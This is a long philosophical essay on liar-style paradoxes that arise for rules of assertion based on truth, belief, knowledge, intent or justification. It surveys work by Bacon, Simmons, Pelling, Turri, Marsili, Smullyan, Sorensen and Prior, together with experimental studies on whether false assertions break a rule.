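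Anyone who accepts the healthy-sentence principle and reasons classically has now proved both G and that G is diseased. Bacon states the result for any theory that includes classical logic and enough basic arithmetic to construct sentences like G. Such a theory either lacks some instance of the principle or proves some sentence and also proves that the sentence is diseased.

Suppose a code allows the speaker to assert only healthy truths, and a commentary explains which statements are healthy. If the commentary includes the principle that what a true healthy statement says is the case, it leads to a conclusion, G, that the code forbids her to assert. If the commentary omits this principle, it leaves open that a healthy statement could be true even though what it says is not the case. People who rely on the speaker would then have no guarantee that they can believe what she says, even when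 she follows the code.

Bacon finds existing theories on both sides of this choice. Gupta and Belnap count everything their theory proves as stable, so they cannot have the principle for all stable sentences. Maudlin and others who explain paradox by ungroundedness assert some sentences that they class as ungrounded. A drafter could also exempt far too much, such as every sentence that contains the word "true". That would exempt both the liar and "'Snow is white' is true". Bacon objects that such a broad label doesn't explain what is wrong with the liar. A drafter who only wants to avoid paradox may not mind, as long as she doesn't want the rule to cover statements about truth.

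The result assumes classical logic, but giving up classical logic doesn't make the label "paradoxical" safe. Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi have constructed paradoxes from that label for several non-classical theories, including one based on K3, a logic that allows sentences to lack a truth value. In K3, one could count a sentence as paradoxical if an absurdity follows from the assumption that either it or its negation is true. Nava replies in *Dissolving the paradoxicality paradox* that Murzi and Rossi need two rules for "is paradoxical", and that we shouldn't expect both to hold without restriction on any understanding of the phrase. If he is right, a drafter can keep the word but has to limit what people may infer from it.

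### Why a new label revives the paradox

A drafter who has given up on a complete classification will still find it difficult to call the worst cases "pathological" and say no more about them. Simmons's *Revenge and Context* explains why, starting from the liar sentence on the board in room 101. If we call that sentence pathological, then it is not true. But that is what it says, so it seems to be true after all.

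The same thing happens without the word "true". In another of Simmons's examples, the board in room 102 contains the expressions "pi", "six" and "the sum of the numbers denoted by expressions on the board in room 102". If the third expression denoted a number, that number would equal itself plus pi plus six, which is impossible. So the third expression denotes nothing. Then the sum of the numbers denoted by expressions on the board in room 102 is pi plus six, and we have used the words of the third expression to refer to that number.

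A label for permission works the same way. Suppose a code contains the exact truth rule but also classes "This assertion is improper" as pathological and gives no verdict on pathological assertions. The code then doesn't permit the assertion. Since "improper" means "not permitted", the assertion is true, and the exact truth rule permits it after all.

Simmons calls this *direct revenge*, because the original sentence returns. He uses *second-order revenge* for paradoxes built from the new label itself, such as "This sentence is false or ungrounded". Calling that sentence true, false or ungrounded leads to a contradiction. A theorist can avoid the contradiction by keeping the label out of the language the theory describes, but then speakers of that language cannot use the label to explain what is wrong with the liar sentence. The theorist also cannot easily dismiss the label as a technical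 term that ordinary speakers don't need. Simmons argues that the theory looks artificial if the label isn't natural, and ought to cover the label if it is.

A language can still contain such a label in some circumstances. *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein, 2011) specifies circumstances in which a sentence that calls another sentence ungrounded is true exactly when the other sentence is ungrounded. Simmons's example shows that those circumstances have to exclude sentences like "This sentence is false or ungrounded". A designer can keep such sentences out of a small artificial language, but a code for English speakers cannot remove them from English.

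Simmons argues that accepting the contradiction, as Priest does for the liar, doesn't avoid revenge either. He defines a sentence's *evaluation set* as the set of all the truth values it has, and considers the sentence X, "The evaluation set of X contains only the value false". Those who think that liar sentences are both true and false will say that X has both values, so its evaluation set contains true and false. But if X is true, its evaluation set contains only false. The two sets must then be the same, which means that true and false are the same value and every false sentence is true. Simmons anticipates the reply that this is just one more acceptable contradiction, and answers that each sentence can have only one evaluation set, because the set lists every value the sentence has.

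Simmons's own solution is that "true" changes what it applies to during a conversation. He compares this to David Lewis's example "France is hexagonal", which is true enough in casual talk but not after someone insists on precision. Once people agree that the sentence on the board is pathological, they assess it by a new standard. The statement "The sentence on the board is not true" is true by that standard, because "true" in that statement still follows the old one. If "permitted" changed in the same way, the speaker could explain that her rule did not permit "This assertion is improper". But the assertion could then be improper by one standard and proper by another, so the drafter would have to say which standard counts.

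### Forbidding without permitting

The usual philosophical rules of assertion forbid some assertions but don't permit any. They are what Turri calls weak rules, because they give only a necessary condition for asserting something. A strong rule gives a condition that is also sufficient, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reports that some philosophers defend a strong rule about knowledge.

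The weak version avoids Pelling's contradiction, but the speaker may still want to explain why she won't say "This assertion is improper". If the rule applies to particular assertions, and she has already broken it by saying "This assertion is improper", she can then say "That assertion was improper". This second assertion is true and doesn't refer to itself, so permitting it would not make it false.

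Gaifman gives a formal account of a similar difference for truth. His procedure evaluates an utterance by tracing the utterances it refers to, and the ones those refer to in turn. It assigns no truth value to the self-referring sentence on line 1 of his example, but it evaluates the same words on line 2 as true.

If the rule applies to sentences instead, as the printed list does, the speaker cannot repeat the same words. She needs another sentence, such as "The first sentence you asked me about is not on the list", which the list can include. A drafter who wants speakers to be able to explain their refusals therefore has a reason to apply the rule to particular assertions, or at least to allow some sentence that reports the same verdict.

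### Stating the rule at a higher level

A drafter could also write several rules, each about a different level of statement. Rule 1 covers statements that don't mention any of the rules. Rule 2 covers statements about Rule 1, Rule 3 covers statements about Rule 2, and so on. The speaker can then say "Rule 1 does not permit this statement". Rule 1 doesn't cover that statement, so the statement is true and Rule 2 can permit it. Each rule can keep its permission half, because no rule covers statements about itself.

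A statement about all the levels, such as "No rule at any level permits this statement", causes a difficulty. If some rule permits it, the statement is false, so that rule permits a falsehood. If no rule permits it, the statement is true, so the rules together do not permit every truth. A drafter who wants them to do so faces Pelling's contradiction again. Levels of truth face the same difficulty, and Simmons argues that the new paradoxes are so similar to the original ones that they should not need different solutions.

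In practice, a code would have only a few levels. Suppose it stops at Rule 3. No rule then permits "No rule in this code permits this statement", so the statement is true and the speaker has no permission to make it. The truth-only rule gives the same result, which is consistent as long as the code includes no claim that it permits every truth. The levels let the speaker explain more of her rule, but the code must still leave some truths without permission.

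### Leaving the verdict open

Bacon proposes a rule that keeps both halves but uses clarity instead of truth. It is unclear whether a man with a borderline amount of hair is bald, and Bacon thinks it is similarly unclear whether the liar sentence is true. If it is unclear whether something is the case, a speaker is in no position to assert that it is or that it isn't. If she knows all the other relevant facts, she is in a position to assert something exactly when it is clear.

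Bacon avoids the new paradox that this rule seems to create with the sentence R, "R is not clearly true". If R is clearly true, then it is true, so it seems to follow that R is not clearly true. But Bacon allows the inference from "R is true" to what R says only if it is clear whether R is clearly true. It follows only that if R is clearly true, that fact is itself unclear. Similarly, if a sentence says that it is impermissible to assert it, Bacon thinks it is unclear whether asserting it is impermissible. This avoids a contradiction, but it means that there is no fact about whether the speaker may say the sentence.

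Bacon admits that this advice is frustrating, since the speaker has to either say the sentence or not. He replies that other rules have the same feature. If Harry is borderline bald, there is no fact about whether one may assert that he is bald. Some would object that a speaker should always be able to find out whether she is following her rule. Bacon answers that vague cases already make this impossible, and that a person doesn't always know whether she knows something.

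When the rule leaves open whether a sentence is allowed, a speaker with no duty to answer can keep quiet. But if she says the sentence, nobody can determine whether she broke the rule, which is a problem for anyone who has to enforce it. The drafter might add "If in doubt, do not say it". This works if "in doubt" means that the speaker is unsure. If it means that the rule leaves the sentence's status unclear, it can also be unclear whether the added instruction applies.

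Another approach restricts inferences about permission and leaves open whether a statement is allowed. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) studies the word "assertible", which applies to a sentence that has a perfect rational justification. The principle "if a sentence is assertible, then what it says is the case" seems obvious but is circular, because it implies that every such justification is sound, including those that rely on the principle itself.

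*A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) applies this idea to "This sentence is not assertible". Under the seemingly obvious principle, supposing that the sentence is assertible implies that it isn't, so it isn't. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so we have just justified it, and it is assertible after all. The paper's system replaces the principle with a weaker rule, which lets one infer what a sentence says only after proving, rather than merely supposing, that the sentence is assertible. The system also uses intuitionistic logic, in which refuting the negation of a sentence does not prove the sentence. Together, these changes block the elementary paradoxes.

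The same restriction would block Pelling's argument at line 2, which supposes that the rule permits an assertion and concludes that the assertion is true. The speaker could still rely on her rule in ordinary cases, where she first establishes that she may say something. But the 2025 system contains only sentences about assertibility, truth and meaningfulness, so its consistency doesn't yet show that a speaker could safely use the restriction when she also talks about everyday things such as shops and trains.

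## Would a rule about belief, knowledge or intent do better?

An honest mistake breaks any rule about truth, and a paradoxical statement can make it unclear whether the speaker has broken the rule. A rule about the speaker's state of mind might avoid both problems. Under the *belief rule*, she may assert only what she believes, and under the *knowledge rule*, only what she knows. An *intent rule* forbids her to assert anything in order to deceive. But for each of these rules, some statement about the speaker's own mind causes a problem similar to the one the liar sentence causes for the truth-only rule.

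### "I do not believe what I am now saying"

A speaker can apply the belief rule to L, the strengthened liar ("What I am now saying is not true"), even if philosophers haven't settled which theory of truth is correct. A speaker who agrees with Maudlin believes that L is not true, so the rule allows her to say so. A speaker who agrees with Kripke believes neither L nor its negation, so the rule forbids her to assert either. But the rule also allows any falsehood that the speaker sincerely believes, however foolish.

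The troublesome statement for this rule is "I do not believe what I am now saying" (B), which is related to Moore's paradox, "It is raining, but I do not believe it". If the speaker believes B, it is false, and if she doesn't, it is true. The belief rule therefore lets her assert B only when it is false. This is perverse but not contradictory, because B has an ordinary truth value that depends on whether she believes it.

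A contradiction follows only if we assume that she knows her own mind unusually well. Two assumptions are enough:

- *Accuracy*: if she believes that she lacks a certain belief, then she does lack it.
- *Completeness*: if she lacks a certain belief, then she believes that she lacks it.

Suppose that accuracy holds. If she believed B, she would believe that she doesn't believe B, and by accuracy she would be right. So she doesn't believe B, which means that B is true and that her rule forbids her to say it. If completeness also holds, she believes that she doesn't believe B. But that is the content of B, so she does believe B, which is a contradiction.

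Real people don't fully meet either assumption. A man may sincerely think that he doesn't believe thirteen is unlucky, yet refuse to sit in row thirteen. Most people also have no opinion about whether they believe things they have never considered. The contradiction therefore shows that nobody can have perfect self-knowledge about B, rather than that the belief rule is inconsistent. Still, a speaker who thinks carefully about B may be unable to reach a stable view, because the argument gives her a good reason to conclude that she doesn't believe B, and if she does conclude that, she believes B.

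### A paradox without truth

The trouble with B may not depend on beliefs being true or false, because Brouwer, in *A Paradox of Rejection*, constructs a similar paradox that doesn't use truth. In his sense, to reject a claim is to take the attitude that a denial expresses. He assumes that nobody can rationally accept and reject the same claim. He considers the claim R, "I reject R", and a person with three kinds of self-knowledge. If she accepts that she has an attitude, she has it. If she has an attitude, she accepts that she has it. If she lacks an attitude, she rejects the claim that she has it.

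Such a person has no good option:

- If she accepts R, she accepts that she rejects it. She is right about her own attitudes, so she also rejects it.
- If she rejects R, she is aware of doing so and accepts that she rejects it. But that is R, so she also accepts it.
- If she does neither, she notices that she doesn't reject R, and so rejects the claim that she rejects it. That claim is R, so she rejects it after all.

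Parsons noted that nobody can coherently deny "I deny this very sentence", but a speaker can choose not to deny it. Brouwer's person cannot escape by keeping quiet, because her attitudes alone cause the problem. Never having thought about R would help an ordinary person, but someone with complete self-knowledge would notice that she had no opinion about it.

Michael Caie, discussing a similar paradox about disbelief, proposes that it can be indeterminate which attitude a person has. Brouwer replies with the claim "I determinately reject this claim". If a person's attitude to this claim is indeterminate, she doesn't determinately reject it. If she has complete self-knowledge, she will notice this, see that the claim is therefore false, and determinately reject it.

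Brouwer concludes that perfect self-knowledge sometimes makes irrationality unavoidable. He regards such irrationality as impermissible but excusable, and so gives up the principle that people ought to do only what they can. He also holds that both accepting and rejecting R would commit a person to absurdities elsewhere only on further assumptions, the most doubtful of which is that anyone who rejects a claim must accept its negation.

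Suppose we add a rule for denials to the belief rule, so that a speaker may answer "Yes" only to what she accepts and "No" only to what she rejects. Brouwer's person both accepts and rejects R, so neither answer would break the rules. If she answered "Yes", listeners would learn that she accepts R, but not whether she also rejects it.

### "I do not know what I am now saying"

The knowledge rule is stricter than the truth-only rule, because people can know only what is true. On any theory that doesn't count L as true, nobody knows L, so the rule forbids the speaker to assert it. She can explain her refusal by saying "I do not know L", which is a different statement from L and one she can know. Under the truth-only rule, her explanation was "L is not true", which is L itself.

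The difficulty moves to N, "I do not know what I am now saying".

1. Suppose the speaker knows N. Then N is true, so she doesn't know it. This contradicts the supposition.
2. So she doesn't know N.
3. That is what N says, and she has just proved it. So she knows N, which contradicts line 2.

This is a simple version of the *knower paradox*, which the logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. According to Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, they offered it as a purified form of the surprise examination, in which a teacher tells students that they will have an exam next week but won't know the day in advance. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* places their result, and a similar result by Montague about necessity, among the generalisations of Tarski's theorem on truth.

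N is harder to deal with than B. A speaker can believe B, in which case she is wrong, but she cannot know N and be wrong. Line 1 therefore needs no assumption about how well she knows her own mind. Line 3 requires only that she can follow a short proof, as a student of logic can, and that a valid proof from known premises gives her knowledge of its conclusion.

Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by denying that valid reasoning always preserves knowledge. A speaker under the knowledge rule would then sometimes know every premise of a proof, see that the proof is valid, and still have no right to assert the conclusion. Another common response is to express knowledge with an *operator* instead of a *predicate*. A predicate attaches to the name of a sentence, as in "'Snow is white' is known", while an operator attaches to the sentence itself, as in "It is known that snow is white". A language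 with only the operator seems unable to express N, because nobody can attach an operator to "what I am now saying". Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that using operators is not by itself enough to escape the contradiction. Having only the operator would in any case be a strange restriction for this speaker, because a rule about everything she asserts invites questions such as "Do you know what you have just said?"

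### Permission to say what one knows

N causes trouble even if the knowledge rule only forbids assertions. If the rule also permits the speaker to assert whatever she knows, "This assertion is improper" causes a further problem, where "improper" again means that the rule doesn't permit it. This statement directly contradicts the exact truth rule, and Pelling argues in his second paper on the subject that it is also paradoxical for the knowledge rule, "though in a different way". One can reconstruct the difference as follows.

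1. Suppose the speaker knows that the assertion is improper. Then it is improper, so the rule doesn't permit it.
2. But the rule permits whatever she knows. So she doesn't know that the assertion is improper.
3. The rule permits only what she knows, so it doesn't permit the assertion. The assertion is therefore improper, as it says.
4. She knows her rule and can follow lines 1 to 3. So she knows that the assertion is improper, which contradicts line 2.

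Under the exact truth rule, finding that the assertion is true was enough for a contradiction. Here line 3 shows only that the assertion is true and the speaker doesn't know it, which is consistent. The contradiction requires line 4, which depends on what she knows about her rule.

Shackel (2014), in *The Nought Belief Paradox*, makes a similar argument about belief, using the proposition *Nought Belief*, "This proposition ought not to be believed". He tests it against two proposed norms. On the truth norm, a proposition ought to be believed if and only if it is true, so Nought Belief is true if and only if it is not true. On the knowledge norm, a proposition ought to be believed if and only if it is known. If Shackel knows Nought Belief, it is true, so he ought not to believe it, and by the norm he doesn't know it. If he doesn't know it, then by the norm he ought not to believe it, which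 makes it true. He can work this out and so come to know it.

Shackel notes that the second argument requires him to know that he doesn't know Nought Belief, which he can prove from the first half of the argument. It also requires that he know the knowledge norm itself, and that his knowledge be preserved through the steps of his reasoning. He therefore takes the contradiction to show that he doesn't know the norm, not that the norm is false. He adds that anyone who has followed the argument can no longer know the norm either.

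The same move would have an odd result for our speaker, because if she can't know that the knowledge rule applies to her, the rule forbids her to tell anyone that it does. The move is also less convincing for a written rule. Philosophers who say that belief or assertion has a certain norm could be wrong, so it makes sense to suppose that nobody knows they are right, but a speaker whose instructions are on a card can read them. If her instructions are that she may assert something if and only if she knows it, the contradiction gives her reason to doubt that any set of permissions could match the card.

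Rosenkranz, in *Problems for factive accounts of assertion*, raises a separate objection to the usual knowledge account. That account combines a duty not to assert what one doesn't know with principles about when one may assert something. He argues that this combination is incoherent on natural assumptions about the logic of "ought", and that the argument extends to other accounts that require assertions to be true.

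Pelling (2013), in *Assertion and safety*, proposes instead that a speaker asserts something properly only if she asserts it *safely*, meaning that she could not easily have asserted falsely in a similar case. This rules out lucky guesses. But the sentence "I am not asserting this safely" leads to a contradiction if the actual case counts among the similar ones. If she asserted it safely in any case, it would be true in that case, so she wouldn't be asserting it safely. She therefore never asserts it safely, which makes it true in every case. That means she could not easily have asserted falsely, so her assertion is safe after all. This argument doesn't require her to know her own rule.

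### A rule against intended deception

Under the intent rule, a logic teacher can write "This sentence is false" on the board whatever its truth value, because she wants her students to study the sentence, not to believe anything false. She doesn't break the truth-only rule either, because she isn't asserting the sentence. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* explains assertion as taking on a commitment by explicitly presenting something as true. The speaker is then open to criticism if the claim is false, and has to defend it against legitimate challenges such as "Is that true?" The teacher has taken on neither responsibility. If a student asks whether the sentence is true, he is doing the exercise rather than challenging her.

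A challenge can also be out of place because the speaker has already shown that her statement is true. It would be odd to ask someone who says "I am uttering a sentence" how she knows, but Marsili still counts her statement as an assertion. So the fact that nobody would challenge the teacher doesn't prove that she isn't asserting anything. She isn't asserting the sentence because she never had a responsibility to defend it.

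The intent rule differs from a rule about truth when a speaker sincerely asserts a liar sentence. Suppose a follower of Maudlin tells a colleague "L is not true" because she believes it and hopes to persuade him. She has not tried to deceive anyone, whichever theory of truth is correct.

The intent rule has its own troublesome statement, "I am saying this to deceive you". Suppose the speaker's only aim is to get her listener to believe it. She then intends to deceive him if and only if she thinks the statement is false. If she knows her own intentions, she thinks it is false if and only if she does not intend to deceive him. So she intends to deceive him if and only if she doesn't. Therefore, a person who knows her own intentions can't have this as her only aim. She can still say the words for another purpose. If she hopes the listener will laugh and trust her more, for example, her statement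 is true and the intent rule forbids it.

This rule permits many statements that people relying on the speaker would want it to forbid. If she repeats a rumour that she believes but hasn't checked, she may say something false without intending to deceive. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, quote Augustine as saying that a speaker who isn't lying may still be at fault for believing what he ought not to believe or for thinking he knows what he doesn't. The belief rule also permits these careless falsehoods, while the knowledge rule forbids them along with false statements that the speaker had every reason to believe.

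A *justification rule* lies between these extremes. It requires the speaker to assert only what she rationally believes, so it forbids careless statements but allows reasonable mistakes. Like the belief rule and the intent rule, it is *non-factive*, meaning that a false assertion can comply with it. The truth-only rule and the knowledge rule are *factive*.

### Truth as an aim

Under a non-factive rule, a speaker who says on good evidence that a shop is open does nothing wrong, even if the shop turns out to be closed. This leaves unexplained why we still find fault with her statement. Marsili (2021), in *Truth*, answers that truth is the aim of assertion and not its rule. A footballer who misses a penalty has failed to score but hasn't committed a foul. Similarly, a speaker whose assertion is false through bad luck has failed to achieve its aim but hasn't broken a rule. Kneer and Marsili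 add that she may then appropriately take the statement back, although no rule requires her to.

Marsili also offers a test for telling rules from aims. If competent and careful people can typically try to meet a condition and fail, that is some evidence that the condition is an aim, because people who do their best to follow a rule typically aren't punished for failing. Careful speakers often try to say something true and fail, so truth looks like an aim.

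The test is weaker than it seems, because people can try and fail to meet an obligation, not only an aim. Kneer and Marsili discuss someone who promises to collect a friend from the airport at eight, and is therefore obliged to, but whose car breaks down on the way. Marsili could answer that people who make such promises typically keep them, but this doesn't distinguish promises from statements, since careful speakers who talk about shops and trains typically say what is true.

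The philosopher John Turri defends the view that truth is part of the rule. According to Marsili, Turri argues that there is no puzzle to solve, because a false assertion can be both improper and permissible without contradiction. Marsili agrees that this is consistent and says that his own proposal explains how it is possible. Turri also holds that rules that require truth can explain the same judgements without an extra assumption about aims, and that each added assumption makes a theory less likely to be true. Marsili replies that each side makes one assumption about how truth and assertion are connected. That seems fair, so the dispute depends on what people actually judge.

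### Do people think false assertions break a rule?

Turri's experiments use stories in which a speaker has good evidence for something that may be false. In *The Distinctive “Should” of Assertability*, 200 American participants read about Maria, a watch collector who is asked whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner. Her reliable but fallible inventory lists one. The inventory was right for some participants and wrong for others. The question came from a curious neighbour in half the stories and from a federal prosecutor in the other half.

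Participants rated whether Maria "should say" that she has the watch, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.36 when the statement would be true and 3.04 when it would be false. Who asked made no significant difference. Turri also wanted to know whether people were really judging something else, such as manners or morals, so he had them rate whether the statement would be false, immoral, irrational, impolite or illegal. Falsehood predicted their answers best, with a standardised coefficient of −0.555, compared with −0.366 for the other four qualities combined. (A standardised coefficient measures how closely the answers follow one rating with the others held constant.)

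In a second experiment, 104 participants considered a father and son who are camping in hunting season and hear two loud bangs. The son asks whether they were gunshots. The average rating for whether the father should say yes was 5.82 when they were gunshots and 2.55 when a vehicle had backfired. Here falsehood was the only significant predictor, with a coefficient of −0.804.

Later experiments obtained the opposite result by changing the story or the question. Kneer and Marsili, who ran some of them, review this work:

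- Kneer asked whether a speaker should make a statement, whether she is permitted to make it and whether it is appropriate. Participants consistently accepted false statements based on good evidence, and they did not accept true statements based on poor evidence. He later found the same pattern among American, German and Japanese participants.
- Reuter and Brössel noticed that in an early version of the watch story Maria knows that her inventory contains some mistakes. When they removed this detail and asked about permissibility, most participants no longer required truth.
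- Marsili and Wiegmann repeated Turri's original experiment and asked participants what they had meant by "should not say". Most had meant that Maria would fail to achieve her aim, not that she would break a rule. When the wording led participants to think about rules instead, most allowed the false statement.

The last of these results could explain why the two sides disagree, and Turri's own comparison with chess fits that explanation. He writes that there is a clear sense in which a player should move her rook if that will checkmate her opponent. But the rules of chess allow the move but don't require it, and she should make it because checkmate is the aim of the game. If participants understood "should" in the same way, Marsili would predict Turri's numbers.

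Another explanation from defenders of factive rules is that an unlucky false assertion does break the rule, but people excuse the speaker and so call her statement permissible. Turri and Blouw found that when someone blamelessly breaks a rule, 49% to 56% of people deny that she broke it. Kneer and Marsili reply that a much larger share of participants accept unlucky assertions. Marsili and Wiegmann also let participants answer that the speaker had broken a rule inadvertently, and almost nobody chose this answer. In another of Kneer's experiments, a woman says there is yoghurt in her fridge. Whether participants found her statement acceptable depended on whether she had good reason to believe it, not on whether they would reproach her.

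Turri has also cited evidence from animals and children. Sparrows and paper wasps have markings that show how well they fight, and they attack individuals whose markings are misleading. Kneer and Marsili point out that this would support at most a rule about truth, since nobody has shown that wasps punish signals that are accurate but unjustified. They object similarly to studies in which small children stop trusting speakers who have been wrong, because those studies did not separate truth from knowledge or good evidence.

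On balance, the experiments favour a rule about good reasons over a rule about truth, at least for everyday matters such as watches and yoghurt. But they show how people judge one another, and someone who writes a rule for a speaker may want it to be stricter than ordinary practice.

### What happens to the paradoxes

If truth is only the aim of assertion, the speaker may say L if she has good reason to believe it, and she no longer has to decide first whether it is true. The strengthened liar remains, because "This assertion misses its aim" now amounts to "This assertion is not true". Anyone who wants to know whether the speaker succeeded still needs a theory of truth.

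The proposal also lets Maudlin's follower describe her assertion that L is not true as permissible but unsuccessful, since she has reasons to make it but accepts that it isn't true either. Yet Marsili holds that anyone who makes an assertion at least purports to be trying to say something true. Maudlin's follower would be purporting to do this while admitting that she expects to fail, so Priest's complaint that Maudlin separates assertion from truth still has some force.

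Marsili lists both of Pelling's papers among the theoretical arguments against factive rules. But self-reference supports the justification rule less clearly than this suggests, because a speaker under that rule can say "I have no good reason to believe this statement". If she has good reason to believe it, the statement is false, which is possible because good reasons sometimes support falsehoods. But if she can tell that she has such a reason, she can also tell that the statement is false, so she has no good reason to believe it after all. That conclusion is the statement itself, so the argument for it seems to give her a good reason to believe it. This leads to a contradiction only if we assume that she can always tell which reasons she has, and few people would claim that about themselves.

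## Can a speaker who never says anything false say so?

A speaker who says "I never say anything false" is talking about everything she says, including that claim. If she does assert only truths, there are some truths she cannot assert, including some about her own reliability.

### A machine that prints only true sentences

Raymond Smullyan, an American logician who wrote many puzzle books, invented a machine that demonstrates this with a handful of symbols. *gödel’s incompleteness illustrated* (2017) describes one version. The machine prints strings of symbols, and some of these strings are sentences about what the machine can print. The *norm* of an expression X is X(X), which is X followed by itself in brackets. There are four kinds of sentence:

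- P(X) means that the machine can print X.
- PN(X) means that the machine can print the norm of X.
- ~P(X) means that the machine cannot print X.
- ~PN(X) means that the machine cannot print the norm of X.

Suppose the machine prints only true sentences. The sentence ~PN(~PN) means that the machine cannot print the norm of ~PN, which is ~PN(~PN) itself. So the sentence is true if and only if the machine cannot print it. If the machine printed it, the sentence would be false, which contradicts our assumption. So the machine cannot print it, and the sentence is true. The machine can't print the opposite sentence, PN(~PN), either, because that one is false.

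A printed list of permitted statements has the same gap, since it cannot truthfully include "This sentence is not on the list". Smullyan's machine shows that the gap doesn't depend on the word "this", which the machine's language lacks. Scientific American describes an even smaller language of his, with only the letters N, P and R. "NP" at the front means "the following cannot be proved", and "R" means "the repeat of". So NPRNPR means that the repeat of NPR, which is NPRNPR itself, cannot be proved.

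English allows the same construction. Smullyan (1957), in *Languages in which self reference is possible*, mentions the philosopher W. V. Quine's version of the liar paradox: "'Yields falsehood when appended to its quotation' yields falsehood when appended to its quotation." If we replace "falsehood" with "a sentence I never assert", we get a sentence that is true as long as the speaker never asserts it. A drafter therefore couldn't prevent such sentences by banning phrases such as "this sentence" and "what I am now saying".

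Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about proof rather than printing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Smullyan's machine is much simpler than the theorem because he gave its language symbols for printing, whereas Gödel had to show that ordinary arithmetic can express facts about proofs.

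### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that the human mind is not a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he reasoned that a machine for proving arithmetical truths can never prove its own Gödel sentence, but a human can see that the sentence is true. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley compared the argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and replied with a sentence that puts Lucas in the machine's position: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

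Suppose Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If it is false, he has asserted a falsehood. If it is true, he has contradicted himself by asserting it, so at least one of his assertions is false. If Lucas asserts only truths, then, he never asserts this sentence, although his colleagues can assert it without trouble.

Philosophers disagree about how much this proves against Lucas. Douglas Hofstadter sided with Whiteley and claimed that we would not even believe such a sentence, and Martin and Engleman defended Lucas against him. The example is useful for a speaker with a rule about truth because it shows that only the person named in the sentence is unable to assert it consistently. Lucas's colleagues can assert it, though each of them has a similar sentence with their own name in it.

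### Blindspots and Moore's paradox

The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls such truths *blindspots*. *Moorean Absurdities and the Nature of Assertion* (Williams, 1996) explains blindspots as possible truths towards which certain attitudes, such as belief, are impossible given some background constraints. The everyday examples come from G. E. Moore, who noticed that it would be absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday but I don't believe that I did" or "I believe that he has gone out, but he has not". Neither is a contradiction, because people forget trips to the cinema and are often wrong about who is at home. A friend can say that Moore went to the pictures but doesn't believe he did, and a week later Moore can say that he went but didn't believe it at the time.

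Sorensen calls Moore's example "It is raining but I do not believe that it is raining" *omissive*, because the speaker reports that she lacks a true belief. If she believes the whole sentence, she believes that it is raining, which makes the second half false. He calls another of Moore's examples, "It is raining but I believe that it is not raining", *commissive*, because the speaker reports a mistaken belief. She can believe this sentence and be right, but only if she has contradictory beliefs about the rain.

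Williams argues that saying such things is absurd because an assertion normally gives a listener some reason to believe that the speaker is sincerely telling the truth. If he believes this of a speaker who says the omissive sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", he has to conclude from her sincerity that she believes it is raining, and from the truth of her words that she doesn't.

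The truth-only rule doesn't forbid Moore's sentences. If it is raining and the speaker is only guessing, "It is raining but I do not believe that it is raining" is true. This omissive sentence is ruled out only if she must also follow the belief rule. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) considers a closer match for the truth-only rule, sentences of the form "p but I do not assert that p". "It is raining, but I do not assert that it is raining" can be true of anyone who says nothing about the weather, but anyone who asserts it also asserts its first half, which makes the second half false.

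Under the knowledge rule, "No one knows anything" is a blindspot for everyone. It might conceivably be true, but anyone who knew it would be a counterexample, so no one may ever say it.

A speaker may also fail to recognise a blindspot as her own. Williams (2015), in *Eliminativism, Dialetheism and Moore’s Paradox*, adapts an example from Sorensen in which a man believes that the non-theism of his mother's nieceless brother's only nephew angers God. The nephew can only be the man himself. If the belief is true, he doesn't believe in God, but holding it requires believing in God. Williams doesn't consider him irrational, since the family tree is hard to work out. He would still break a rule against false statements by stating his belief.

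### Claims about a whole record

Suppose a speaker has made three statements today: "The shop is open", "The train has left" and "It is raining". The table shows what happens if her fourth and last statement of the day is a claim about everything she says today.

| The three earlier statements | "Everything I say today is true" | "Something I say today is false" |
|---|---|---|
| all true | a truth-teller sentence | a liar sentence |
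| at least one false | false | true |

A speaker who says "Everything I say today is true" makes a false claim if any of their earlier statements that day was false. If the earlier statements were all true, the truth of the claim depends only on the claim itself, so Kripke's procedure gives it no truth value. A rule that permits only true statements, and counts only grounded statements as true, therefore forbids the claim even when the speaker has said nothing false.

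"Something I say today is false" has the opposite problem. A speaker who has already said something false today can say it truthfully. If she hasn't, she faces the paradox that Kripke found in Moore's answer to Russell.

A listener learns little from hearing a speaker claim never to say anything false. Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* is set on an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Nobody there can say "I am not a knight", since it would be false from a knight and true from a knave. Every inhabitant can say "I am a knight", since it is true from a knight and false from a knave, so a visitor who hears it can't tell which kind the speaker is.

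In the oldest claim of this kind, Epimenides the Cretan says that all Cretans are liars. Norton quotes Bertrand Russell's version from 1908, which adds the condition that all other statements by Cretans are certainly lies. Without that condition there need be no paradox, because if any other Cretan has ever said something true, Epimenides is just wrong.

In 1961 the logician Arthur Prior drew a stranger conclusion from such cases. His reasoning applies to our speaker's fourth statement, "Something I say today is false", as follows:

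1. Suppose the fourth statement is false. Then nothing she says today is false. But the fourth statement is one of the things she says today, so this is a contradiction.
2. So the fourth statement is true, and something she says today is false.
3. The false statement can't be the fourth, so she has said something else today that is false.

We seem to have proved, without looking at the shop, the train or the weather, that she made a mistake about one of them. If she made none, Prior's conclusion is that she cannot have said that something she says today is false, even though she spoke those words. Whether she managed to say it depends on whether the train has left. This is hard to accept, but the reasoning is short and uses only classical logic, together with the assumption that a statement is true exactly when what it says is the case. (Bacon's view that people say things with paradoxical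 sentences, though not the things one would expect, fits well with this result.)

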